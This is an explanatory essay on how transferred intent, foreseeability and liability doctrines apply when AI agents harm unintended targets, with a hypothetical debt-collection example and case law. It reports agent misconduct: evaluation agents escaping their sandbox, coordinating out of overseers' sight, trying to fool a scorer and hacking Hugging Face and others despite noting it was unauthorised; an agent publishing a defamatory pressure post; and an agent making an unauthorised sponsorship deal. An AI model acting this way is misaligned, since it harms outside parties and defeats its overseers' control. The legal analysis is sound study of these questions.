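# Transferred intent and foreseeability when AI agents harm unintended targets

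## AI agents, the people around them and the ways a task goes wrong

Transferred intent and foreseeability are legal ideas that help courts decide who is responsible for harm to a person nobody meant to hurt. Under transferred intent, which English lawyers call transferred malice, an intent to harm one person counts as intent toward the person actually harmed. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Courts developed both ideas for human wrongdoers. People and firms now give many of their tasks to AI agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal. It is unsettled how far either idea applies when no human chose the step that caused the harm.

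Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An agent is built around a language model, which produces text in answer to a prompt. The software around the model lets it split a large task into smaller ones, store information outside itself, and use tools, which are connections to other programs. Through these tools, the agent can search the web, read a company's records, send an email or make a payment.

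The tools matter most for liability. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may learn nothing more until the agent has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket. Yao says that the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". When a task involves other people, the "how" can include whom to contact and what to tell them.

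### The people around an agent

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work on real tasks. The user gives it a particular instruction, and in a small business the user and the deployer may well be the same person. The third party gives no instruction but suffers the harm.

A recent eviction in North Carolina illustrates these roles. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) recounts the case from local reporting. In December 2025, an apartment complex told its residents that an AI agent named Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Laura Mack later fell $4,000 behind, and Olivia agreed by email that she could pay on November 30. The landlord, which says it knew nothing of the promise, evicted her. The complex was the deployer. Mack was the third party, and she thought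 Olivia's emails came from the leasing office. By the landlord's account, no human gave any instruction about her, so there was no user.

Value alignment is the effort to make models behave as people want. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that this work has so far concentrated on the relationship between a model's provider and its user and has largely left out third parties. This is one reason people in Mack's position get little protection from the technology itself.

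### J. Lee and the $4,000

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to recover $4,000 from a customer called J. Lee. This is fairly realistic, since *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes an Indian collection platform whose AI call centre had built up 315,000 call recordings by the time a security researcher found them exposed. The firm's task can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Case | Instruction | What the agent does | Who suffers |
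|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Recover $4,000 from J. Lee | Picks the wrong J. Lee and tells that person's employer about the debt | A namesake who owes nothing and loses a job |
| Variant 2 | Recover $4,000 from J. Lee | Identifies the right J. Lee, but its message goes astray | A stranger whose colleagues read the message and take the stranger for a debtor |
| Variant 3 | Recover $4,000 from J. Lee | Reaches the right J. Lee with a forged court notice | The real debtor |
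| Variant 4 | Ruin J. Lee | Picks the wrong J. Lee and carries out the order | A namesake with no connection to the firm |

Variant 1 is a case of mistaken identity, since the agent did what it set out to do but to the wrong person. Variant 2 is a case of bad aim, since the agent had the right person but the delivery failed. Criminal lawyers have long distinguished the two. A gunman who shoots a passer-by in the dark, taking him for an enemy, has mistaken his identity, while one who fires at an enemy and hits a bystander has aimed badly. Ghanayim and Kremnitzer, in *Mistaken Identity and Error in Performance*, treat them as separate categories in discussing transferred malice in Canadian law. Either mistake causes wrong-target harm, meaning harm to a party other than the one the instruction concerned.

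This old distinction is harder to draw when someone acts through an agent. In variant 1, the error is one of identity if we judge it by the agent's search through the records. But nobody at the firm confused the two Lees, and the firm had its own customer in mind throughout, so from its side the error looks more like a shot that missed.

In variant 3 the agent pursues the right person for the right debt, but it causes wrong-means harm by using a method nobody authorised. Yao's example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao concedes that permission for broad outreach could be read as including or excluding such a deal, and would ask whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the man shared or a route the agent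 chose without consulting him. Forgery is an easy case under that test, because no one would read "recover $4,000" as permission to fake court papers, but ten phone calls a day to J. Lee would be harder to judge.

An agent can also replace the goal it was given. Suppose J. Lee answers the first demand with an insult, and the agent stops trying to recover the $4,000 and starts trying to ruin J. Lee's reputation online. Yao calls this kind of departure "autonomous drift", though the term also covers an agent that changes its intermediate steps without checking back with the user. It can be hard for an outsider to tell a replaced goal from wrong means. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden follow-up messages work and escalates into harassment. This may look like a vendetta to the person receiving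 the messages, but the agent's goal is still fewer cancellations, so this is a case of wrong means, like the forged notice.

Variant 4 involves the same mistaken identity as variant 1, but the instruction was malicious from the start. The main division in *Who Owns This Agent?* is between benign operators, who cause harm unintentionally, and malicious ones, who deploy an agent to cause it. It divides the benign cases into failures of the agent and failures of the operator, such as giving the agent a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints". The table doesn't include enough detail to tell which kind of failure occurred in variant 1. The mix-up is the agent's failure if the firm supplied a customer number and a date of birth, but much of the failure is the firm's if it supplied only the name "J. Lee".

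### Fault, cause and liability without fault

An injured person can bring a civil case, usually for money, while the state brings criminal cases and may punish. One event can lead to both. For example, the J. Lee in variant 3 could sue over the forged notice, and a prosecutor could also bring charges if there is someone to charge.

Criminal liability normally depends on a state of mind, and American lawyers grade states of mind with the help of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes. Its provisions on culpability are the part that has influenced American criminal law most, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). Applied to harmful results, the four grades are these:

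- *Purpose*: causing the result is the person's conscious object. The firm that orders an agent to ruin J. Lee has purpose as to the ruin.
- *Knowledge*: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. A firm would have it if every trial run ended with a letter to the debtor's employer and it launched the agent anyway.
- *Recklessness*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager who hears that the agent confuses customers with the same name, and shrugs, may be reckless.
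- *Negligence*: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not. Here the manager never asked how the agent tells one J. Lee from another.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. When a criminal statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a firm that was only negligent cannot be convicted of many offences. The Code also applies its grades of fault to each element of an offence separately, so a person can act with purpose as to one element and a lesser grade of fault as to another.

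Civil law has fewer levels of fault than criminal law. Tort, which covers wrongs such as careless injury, mostly distinguishes intent from negligence, and it can treat knowledge that a result is practically sure to follow ("substantial certainty") as intent. Negligence is also easier to establish in tort than in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the British version, in which the claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, harm and loss. People owe the duty to those their carelessness could foreseeably injure. The same conduct becomes criminal only when it shows a disregard for life and safety serious enough to count as a crime.

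Besides being at fault, the defendant must have caused the harm. Conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The firm is a factual cause in every variant, since without its instruction there would have been no message. Legal cause, or proximate cause, is narrower. It requires a link between conduct and harm close enough for the law to hold the defendant answerable, and courts often decide that by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Yao argues that agents make this test hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce and a user cannot predict the path an agent will take. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends heavily on how one describes it. Hardly anyone could have foreseen a message to this particular Lee's employer, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent searching by name will sometimes confuse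 people with the same name.

Some rules impose liability without requiring fault. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay regardless of its intent or care. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is for an employee's. Even the *Model Penal Code* allows conviction without fault for minor offences, and for others where a legislature plainly intended it.

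A debt collection case that did not involve an AI agent is very close to variant 1. In *LVNV Funding v. Rodriguez* (California Court of Appeal, 2024), a collector sued Yolanda Rodriguez for $3,627.30 that a different Yolanda Rodriguez owed. The collector dropped the suit after she showed the mistake, but she pursued her own claim under a federal statute, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. The trial judge threw out her claim, reasoning that she could see from the papers that the address was not hers. The appeal court disagreed, holding that the statute imposes strict liability and that a collector who sues a namesake misrepresents the debt, even if the confusion is honest. A collector can still avoid liability by proving that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. This defence makes the rule fairly close to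 negligence with the burden of proof on the collector. The court did not decide whether LVNV could prove the defence; it found only that Rodriguez's claim had "minimal merit" and sent the case back.

The statute covers much more than mistaken lawsuits. Under the *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* (the US Federal Trade Commission's edition of the text), a collector generally may not discuss a debt with outsiders such as an employer, which would cover variant 1 and probably variant 2. A collector also may not pass off a document as coming from a court, as in variant 3. The firm in the example may still fall outside the Act, which mostly exempts creditors who collect their own debts in their own name. A creditor loses that exemption if it uses another name that suggests an outside collector is involved. An agent that signed its letters as an invented collection agency could therefore bring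 its firm under the Act even though nobody at the firm chose the name.

### Why the example is hard

In variants 1, 2 and 4, the victim was chosen by something that is not a legal person, rather than by whoever gave the order. In variant 3, the firm chose J. Lee but not the forgery.

An AI agent cannot be a defendant under present law. The *Model Penal Code* defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. In agency law, which is civil, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American rules, for the position that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent and is "at present" an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt reads "at present" as leaving room for change, and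 legal scholars disagree about whether the law should change.

That leaves the humans, whose states of mind may not match what happened. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes how a learning system can come to do something that would be a crime if a human did it with the requisite intent, even though no programmer or owner told it to. The owner might then be negligent but lack the intent that serious offences require. In variant 3, a clerk who forged the court notice would have acted with purpose, but when the agent forges it, nobody at the firm has acted with that purpose.

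*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that, without new infrastructure to tie each agent to a legal principal in real time, the harm agents do can't be traced to a clearly identifiable legal person. That seems too strong in J. Lee's case, where everyone knows which firm started the agent and gave it the customer records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat a system in that position as the deployer's instrument. Yao reports that a California statute, AB 316, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

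Even with a defence removed, the namesake in variant 1 still needs a legal ground for holding the firm liable, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents. The possible grounds are the firm's intent, its negligence, its similarity to an employer, liability without fault, and a judgment on the agent's own conduct. They lead to different outcomes across the four variants.

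## Recorded cases of agents harming people no one meant to harm

The J. Lee example is fictional, but in 2026 several agents harmed people or companies that their instructions never mentioned. Most of the well-documented incidents involve wrong means, like the forged court notice in variant 3. Clear cases of mistaken identity, like variant 1, are harder to find.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026 during a test by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of how well several of its models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which models write working attacks on known security flaws (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag.

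Each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would fail the task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records and took no payment.

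OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and meant them to work separately. Many of them had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Others answered, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

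Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have stopped there and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. They targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Most stopped early on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

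OpenAI (2026) first said, on July 21, that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post under the same title, lists the search for particular solutions as a lesser motive, along with access to shared infrastructure and credentials. The later account deserves more weight because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. But the investigators could not read that much text themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They warn that these helpers often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

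On either account, nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the attack did not help OpenAI's test. The scorer OpenAI used never checked how an agent had found its flag.

The agents attacked the company they meant to attack, and some of their reasoning shows that they recognised they might lack authorisation. OpenAI quotes one agent describing the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it.

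A human employee who reasoned like this would have had the intent that hacking offences require, but it is unclear whether anyone had it here. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has considered how to establish it when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

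Hugging Face suffered limited harm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models and datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI later said that some agents had also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

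The agents also affected parties even less connected to the original task. They took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched the attack from there. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the customer had left open an entry point through which anyone on the internet could run code, so this victim may also have been careless. OpenAI found that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident.

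OpenAI's responsibility may depend most on what it knew beforehand, and different parts of the company knew different things. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out the software store. A security team closed one route of attack and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that outage did not know about the board or grasp what it meant.

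OpenAI had also chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The monitors that read agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system available in July might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors knowing about the incident.

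This shows that OpenAI staff had seen agents escape their isolation and communicate without permission several weeks earlier, but not that anyone there expected an attack on another company. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. It is hard to foresee as "a break-in at Hugging Face", but there was plenty of warning of "agents getting out and interfering with other people's systems".

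### The speaking slot at Davos

The Davos agent harmed its user through an ordinary promise, committing him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao takes the facts from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. While the user, Sebastian Heyneman, slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman learned of the deal the next morning and said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

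This case also involved no confusion about identity. Unusually for a case of wrong means, much of the loss fell on the person who gave the instruction. The other side was harmed too, because it had negotiated a sponsorship that its supposed sponsor could not afford.

The Davos organisers could exclude Heyneman from something he wanted, but Laura Mack, the North Carolina tenant whose landlord disowned an agent's promise, had no comparable leverage. Who bears the loss from an unauthorised promise can therefore depend as much on bargaining power as on fault, at least until a court intervenes.

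Heyneman knew nothing about the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it, though he knew he had left the agent to write to strangers on his behalf overnight. It is less clear whether a reasonable person would have expected the agent to spend money, since a request for a speaking slot does not obviously involve a payment.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack naming Scott Shambaugh, who had only closed its request to change matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh is one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes go into the code, and matplotlib's policy requires a human who understands each new contribution.

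The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and personal information. It published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He thought it was ineffective in his case, but he worried that a future employer's AI system might find it and report that he was a bigot. The agent later apologised in another post.

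The person running the agent eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes a harmless assignment to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator also told the agent to blog often about its work, so that the operator could follow its progress without reading messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After complaints came in, the operator told the agent to be more professional, but left it running for six days after the post.

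The file that defined the agent's personality is more revealing. It contained instructions to have strong opinions, to push back and not to "stand down" when the agent was right. It also prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, but allowed everything else. Nothing in it called for an attack on anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when some of the combative lines appeared. If the operator wrote them, a hostile reply to a rejection was fairly predictable. If the agent added them, the operator's fault lies more in never checking the file for changes.

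This assumes that the statement is true. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the post at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. His evidence for autonomy includes an unbroken 59-hour run of activity and long, error-filled posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. However, the operator is anonymous, and no outsider has seen logs beyond the agent's public activity. These are one man's estimates, but as the victim he had no obvious reason to favour the operator. If the operator did order or approve the post, then a person used software to attack someone, and the case was not a misfire.

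If the agent did act alone, it may have used the wrong means to pursue its original goal, or it may have replaced that goal. In its first post, it asked readers to judge code on its merits, which fits an agent still trying to get its change accepted. In a second post, it described the dispute as a war and advised others to fight back, which suggests that its goal had become retaliation. If the operator had stayed silent, it would have been difficult to find someone to sue, because the operator had switched between models from several companies and no single company could see everything the agent did.

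### Mistaken identity and lost instructions

The closest parallel to the J. Lee mix-up happened between agents. On July 13 an agent on the Hugging Face attackers' message board admitted that it had confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent, which triggered an action. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. There is no sign that the mistaken post hurt an outsider, but it arose much as variant 1 does, from treating a name as proof of identity.

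Agents can also lose their instructions. Summer Yue wrote of an agent in February, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Compaction summarizes an agent's earlier conversation when it grows too long for the model to handle, and the summary can omit details. A collection agent might lose the line "never contact an employer" this way but keep "recover $4,000". Its manager would have given a careful instruction and would have no reason to think the agent had lost it.

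Agents have also damaged the property of the organization that instructed them. OpenAI reports that, besides the July 4 outage, the agents had gained full administrative control of one of its research clusters by July 19. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents took destructive action to stop other agents from transferring private data, so part of the damage came from agents trying to limit the harm.

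OpenAI's test was not an isolated case. The Independent Tribune reports that Anthropic's Claude models breached the systems of three companies after April 2026, and that a Meta model hacked a company during a security test. Meta blamed Irregular, the firm running the test, for a configuration error that gave the model internet access. The error explains how the model could reach the company, but not why it attacked it. If the model misidentified a real business as a practice target, the case belongs with variant 1. If it identified the business as real and attacked anyway, the case is closer to the attack on Hugging Face. The error also places Irregular between the developer and the victim, and Irregular had no more wish to cause harm than Meta did.

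None of these cases clearly involves a malicious instruction like the one in variant 4. The only serious doubt concerns Shambaugh's anonymous operator.

| Kind of misfire | Case | What the human asked for | Lawful instruction? | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong means | Hugging Face | Solve a hacking exercise through one specified flaw | Yes | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and the holders of four other accounts |
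| Wrong means | Davos | Arrange a speaking slot or meetings | Yes | The user, and the people who negotiated with the agent |
| Wrong means or replaced goal | Shambaugh | Fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it | Yes, if the operator's statement is true | Shambaugh |
| Mistaken identity | Confused names on the message board | Solve a hacking exercise | Yes, though the agents had long since left it behind | No known outsider |
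| Mistaken identity or wrong means | Meta's security test | Take part in a security test | Yes | A company outside the test |

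## The first view: a harmful intent follows the act to whoever is hit

Intent is the oldest of the possible grounds for holding someone liable to an unintended victim. English courts were convicting people on the basis of transferred intent by the sixteenth century. *The Prosser Myth of Transferred Intent* (Kutner, 2016) quotes two examples from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law. In one, a man shoots at A and kills B. In the other, he lays poison for A, and B takes it. Blackstone wrote that both are murder because of the man's earlier intent, "which the law transfers from one to the other". The poisoner is more like the user of an AI agent than the gunman is, because he sets something in motion and then no longer controls whom it reaches.

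The leading English case is *R v Latimer* (1886). Latimer swung his belt at a man in a pub, and the belt glanced off him and badly wounded a woman standing nearby. The jury found that hitting her was an accident and that he had no reason to expect it. The court still upheld his conviction for maliciously wounding her, because he had acted with malice toward the man.

This view is appealing because Latimer meant to wound somebody and did, so he had the state of mind the offence requires and caused the harm it forbids. Only luck decided who got hurt, and it seems odd to convict an attacker of a lesser offence because he aimed badly.

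Even without the rule, someone who shoots at A and kills B would be guilty of attempting to murder A, and often of the manslaughter of B. Stark (2023), in *Recycled Malice*, points out that the rule took shape before English law had a general crime of attempt, when the judge Edward Coke feared that the offender would otherwise escape punishment. Most legal systems now punish attempts, so defenders of the rule have to show that one conviction for the full offence is fairer than convictions for two lesser ones.

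### Where the transfer stops

Courts do not transfer intent to every kind of harm. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting with, missed them and broke a window. The jury found that he meant to hit the people but did not mean to break the window. The court quashed his conviction for malicious damage to property because an intent to injure people could not replace an intent to damage property. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if the jury had found him reckless about the window. Stark concludes from this case that, in general, a guilty state of mind can transfer only within the same offence.

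The *Model Penal Code* reaches a similar result by treating the problem as one of causation. Under section 2.03(2), purpose or knowledge is still enough when the result differs from the plan only because a different person or different property is harmed, or because the planned harm would have been worse. Otherwise, the harm must be of the same kind as the planned harm and must not be "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on liability. Husak (1996), in *Transferred Intent*, finds that phrase too vague to settle the hard cases.

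Some of those cases involve more than one victim. In *People v. Bland* (2002), decided by the Supreme Court of California, a gang member named Bland and another man fired into a car in Long Beach. They killed the driver, who belonged to a rival gang, and wounded two passengers, who apparently belonged to none. A jury convicted Bland of one murder and two attempted murders, though on one reading of the evidence he wanted to kill only the driver.

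The court held that an intent to kill one person extends to everyone the shooter actually kills, even when the intended target is among the dead. It rejected the idea that the first victim "uses up" the intent, and quoted a Maryland court's description of a guilty mind as "an elastic thing of unlimited supply". But the court refused to extend the intent to people who survive, so Bland could be guilty of attempting to murder the passengers only if he meant to kill them too. This ruling did not help him, because the court found that the trial judge's instructions had not prejudiced him.

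Prosecutors can sometimes prove that further intent from the method of attack. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Canizales* (2019) discusses the "kill zone" theory, under which a jury may infer that an attacker meant to kill everyone around the main target to make sure the target died. An AI agent makes this sort of attack easy. A user who orders an agent to wreck the accounts of every J. Lee it can find, so as not to miss the right one, intends to harm each of them, so there is no need to transfer intent.

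*Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 1994)* set a different limit. A man had stabbed a pregnant woman, who later gave birth prematurely, and the child died after four months. To call this murder, the court would have had to transfer the man's intent from the mother to the fetus and then from the fetus to the child, and also rely on the English rule that an intent to cause grievous bodily harm is enough for murder. The House of Lords refused to extend murder that far, but allowed that the man could be guilty of manslaughter. Lord Mustill's opinion is often quoted for its low regard for the whole doctrine, which he thought worth keeping for "rough justice" despite "its lack of any sound intellectual basis".

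The bar on double transfer probably matters less for AI agents than it may seem. If a bullet ricochets off two walls and hits the wrong person, intent transfers only once, from the intended victim to the actual one. The same should hold for a malicious order that passes through three agents before it reaches the wrong person.

It is less settled whether the actual victim has to be foreseeable. Husak reports that the English scholar Glanville Williams thought ordinary people's sense of justice would limit the doctrine to defendants who were at least negligent toward the person they hit. Husak is inclined to disagree, because an attacker who could not have known about the bystander caused the same harm with the same wickedness as any other murderer. Stark thinks the victims in real cases were usually easy to foresee, but the jury in *Latimer* thought otherwise about the victim in that case.

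Stark also discusses the 1611 case of Agnes Gore, who poisoned a man's medicine. He fell ill, and so did another person who tried it. That person complained to the apothecary, who drank some to defend his reputation and died. Nobody could have predicted that sequence, but it was quite predictable that someone other than the patient might swallow the medicine.

### Whether an intent can move at all

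Most scholars agree that intents do not literally move from one person to another, and they disagree about what to do with a rule that rests on a fiction. Husak's example is a man called Smith, who shoots at Black, misses, and kills White, a bystander in plain view. Husak sets out the argument that the doctrine has to defeat:

1. To commit murder is to kill a human being intentionally.
2. Smith therefore counts as a murderer only if there is a particular person, Black or White, whom he meant to kill and did kill.
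3. Smith did not kill Black.
4. Smith killed White, but not intentionally.
5. So there is nobody whom Smith killed intentionally.
6. So Smith is not guilty of murder.

Transferred intent works by denying step 4. The law deems Smith to have killed White intentionally, although he did not. Husak objects that this explains nothing. Smith neither had the purpose of killing White nor was practically certain that he would, and modern murder statutes usually require one of those states of mind. If lawyers may deem Smith's intent to cover White, they could just as well deny step 3 and deem Black to be dead, which Husak calls the doctrine of "transferred death". His point is fair, because a fiction gives no guidance about when to stop using it. Nobody thinks that a hunter who aims at a duck and kills a person is a murderer, but the fiction alone doesn't explain why the intent to kill the duck doesn't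 transfer to the person.

Some scholars, whom Husak calls purists, accept the whole argument and would convict Smith of attempted murder and manslaughter. Husak tests their view with the case of Arthur, who wants two people dead and fires one bullet at each. Each bullet misses its target and kills the other person. The purists' reasoning implies that Arthur has murdered nobody, which is hard to believe because he set out to kill two people and killed both.

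Husak's own solution keeps the six steps but changes the punishment. He argues that punishment should match the seriousness of the crime, which depends on the harm done and the offender's culpability. Smith caused a death and was as culpable as an ordinary murderer, so he should get a murderer's sentence even though he did not technically commit murder. The same test explains the duck case, because a hunter is much less culpable than a murderer. It also implies that a gunman who kills his target and a bystander with one bullet deserves less punishment than someone who meant to kill both. The court in *Bland* saw some force in that distinction but found no difference that the law could recognise.

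In *The Significance of Transferred Intent*, Westen (2013) doubts Husak's solution, which he had once accepted. People feel surest that Smith is responsible when the actual victim was reasonably foreseeable and was harmed by the same kind of threat that Smith aimed at the intended victim. Husak's formula of harm plus culpability doesn't explain why either fact should matter. Both conditions are useful for thinking about AI agents. Suppose a user orders an agent to flood J. Lee with abusive messages. If the messages reach another J. Lee, the threat is the same and the victim is easy to foresee. If the flood crashes a mail server and a clinic misses an urgent referral, the harm comes from a different threat, and it is much harder to say that the user caused it on purpose.

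Westen also argues that a conviction, apart from the sentence, labels what the offender did, and that this label should be fair. Tomlin (2022), in *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, finds support for this in English practice. In England, attempted murder and manslaughter can both carry a life sentence, so judges could already punish Smith as severely as a murderer, yet the courts have kept the doctrine. Evidently, people want him convicted of murder, not just given an equally severe sentence for another crime.

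But Tomlin thinks the label creates its own problem, because saying that Smith murdered White leaves out Black, whom Smith tried to kill. The court uses the wrong done to Black to build a crime against White. How much this matters depends on whether an attempt wrongs its target or is only a fact about the attacker. Tomlin believes it wrongs the target, even one who never finds out, and compares it to a spouse's undiscovered affair. The comparison fits attacks by AI agents fairly well, because if an agent ruins a different J. Lee, the one the user hated may never learn of the attempt.

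The obvious remedy is to convict Smith of both crimes, and courts sometimes do this. Stark describes the case of Nathaniel Grant, who chased a man into a London shop and fired two shots at him. The man was unhurt, but one bullet paralysed a five-year-old girl and the other wounded a second bystander. Grant was guilty of attempting to murder the man and of wounding both bystanders with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. This result accounts for the wrong to the intended victim, but it counts Grant's single intent three times. Stark calls this "recycling" and finds no good justification for it. He would convict an attacker of the attempt on the intended victim and ask separately what fault the attacker showed toward anyone else.

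The critics seem to have the stronger argument, since the doctrine's defenders rely mostly on the intuition that Smith is a murderer. But the debate has limited practical consequences for a malicious user of an AI agent, because both sides agree that Smith has committed at least one serious crime. They disagree about what to call that crime and whether White's death should count as intentional.

### Intent toward a particular person or toward anyone

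There is also a way to convict Smith of murder without any fiction, which is to deny step 2. The scholar Joshua Dressler, whose view Husak discusses, reads the crime of murder as requiring an intent to kill *a* human being, and no particular one. Smith intended to kill a human being and he killed one. The two readings of "intentional killing" come apart as follows:

- *Particular*: there is some person whom Smith both intended to kill and killed.
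- *Type*: Smith intended to kill some person or other, and he killed some person.

Eldar, another criminal law scholar, calls the intent to harm a particular person object-specific and the intent to harm a person, whoever it is, type-oriented. Smith has type-oriented intent but not object-specific intent. The court in *Bland* declined to choose between saying that intent transfers and saying that it never needed a particular target, because a killer is guilty of murdering everyone who dies under either explanation.

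Defenders of the type reading cite a terrorist who fires into a crowd without caring whom he hits. He is plainly a murderer, though he had nobody in particular in mind. Husak replies that the terrorist still kills his victim intentionally, whereas White died by accident, so the example doesn't help with Smith. Husak sees no clear basis for preferring either reading of a bare murder statute. Some statutes settle the question in their wording. A law against harming a person with intent to harm "such person" requires the victim to be the person the defendant meant to harm, while other statutes expressly cover third parties.

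AI agents make the distinction more important because they find their victims by description. A gunman aims at someone in front of him, but a user who types "J. Lee" or "whoever wrote this review" may never have seen the person. If the user wants to hurt one known enemy, the namesake in variant 4 is an unintended victim. If the user would be content with whichever J. Lee the agent turned up, the namesake is an intended victim, much like the terrorist's. The court must ask which of these the user had in mind on the particular reading but not on the type reading, and the only evidence may be a one-line instruction. Tomlin tentatively suggests that in cases of mistaken identity the attacker wrongs both the person named and the person physically attacked.

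A drawback of the type reading is that only causation limits it. Stark imagines a man who sets fire to somebody's newspapers to keep warm. The fire spreads to a plastic bin and then to a shop, and does £1 million of damage. The man intended to burn another person's property, so on the type reading his intent covers all of the damage. A user who orders an agent to delete one customer's file would be in much the same position if the agent wiped the whole database. It seems wrong to treat either of them as having intended the larger loss, even though the kind of harm is the same.

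### The civil version

Transferred intent in tort lets an injured person sue for an intentional tort even if the defendant intended a different victim or a different tort. Kutner separates these two versions, which lawyers often treat as one. In third-party transfer, the defendant intends a certain result for A but B suffers it instead, as when a punch aimed at A hits B. In interchangeable intent, the defendant intends one tort and commits another. For example, someone who fires a gun only to frighten a person but hits them has intended an assault (making a person fear imminent contact) and committed a battery (harmful or offensive contact).

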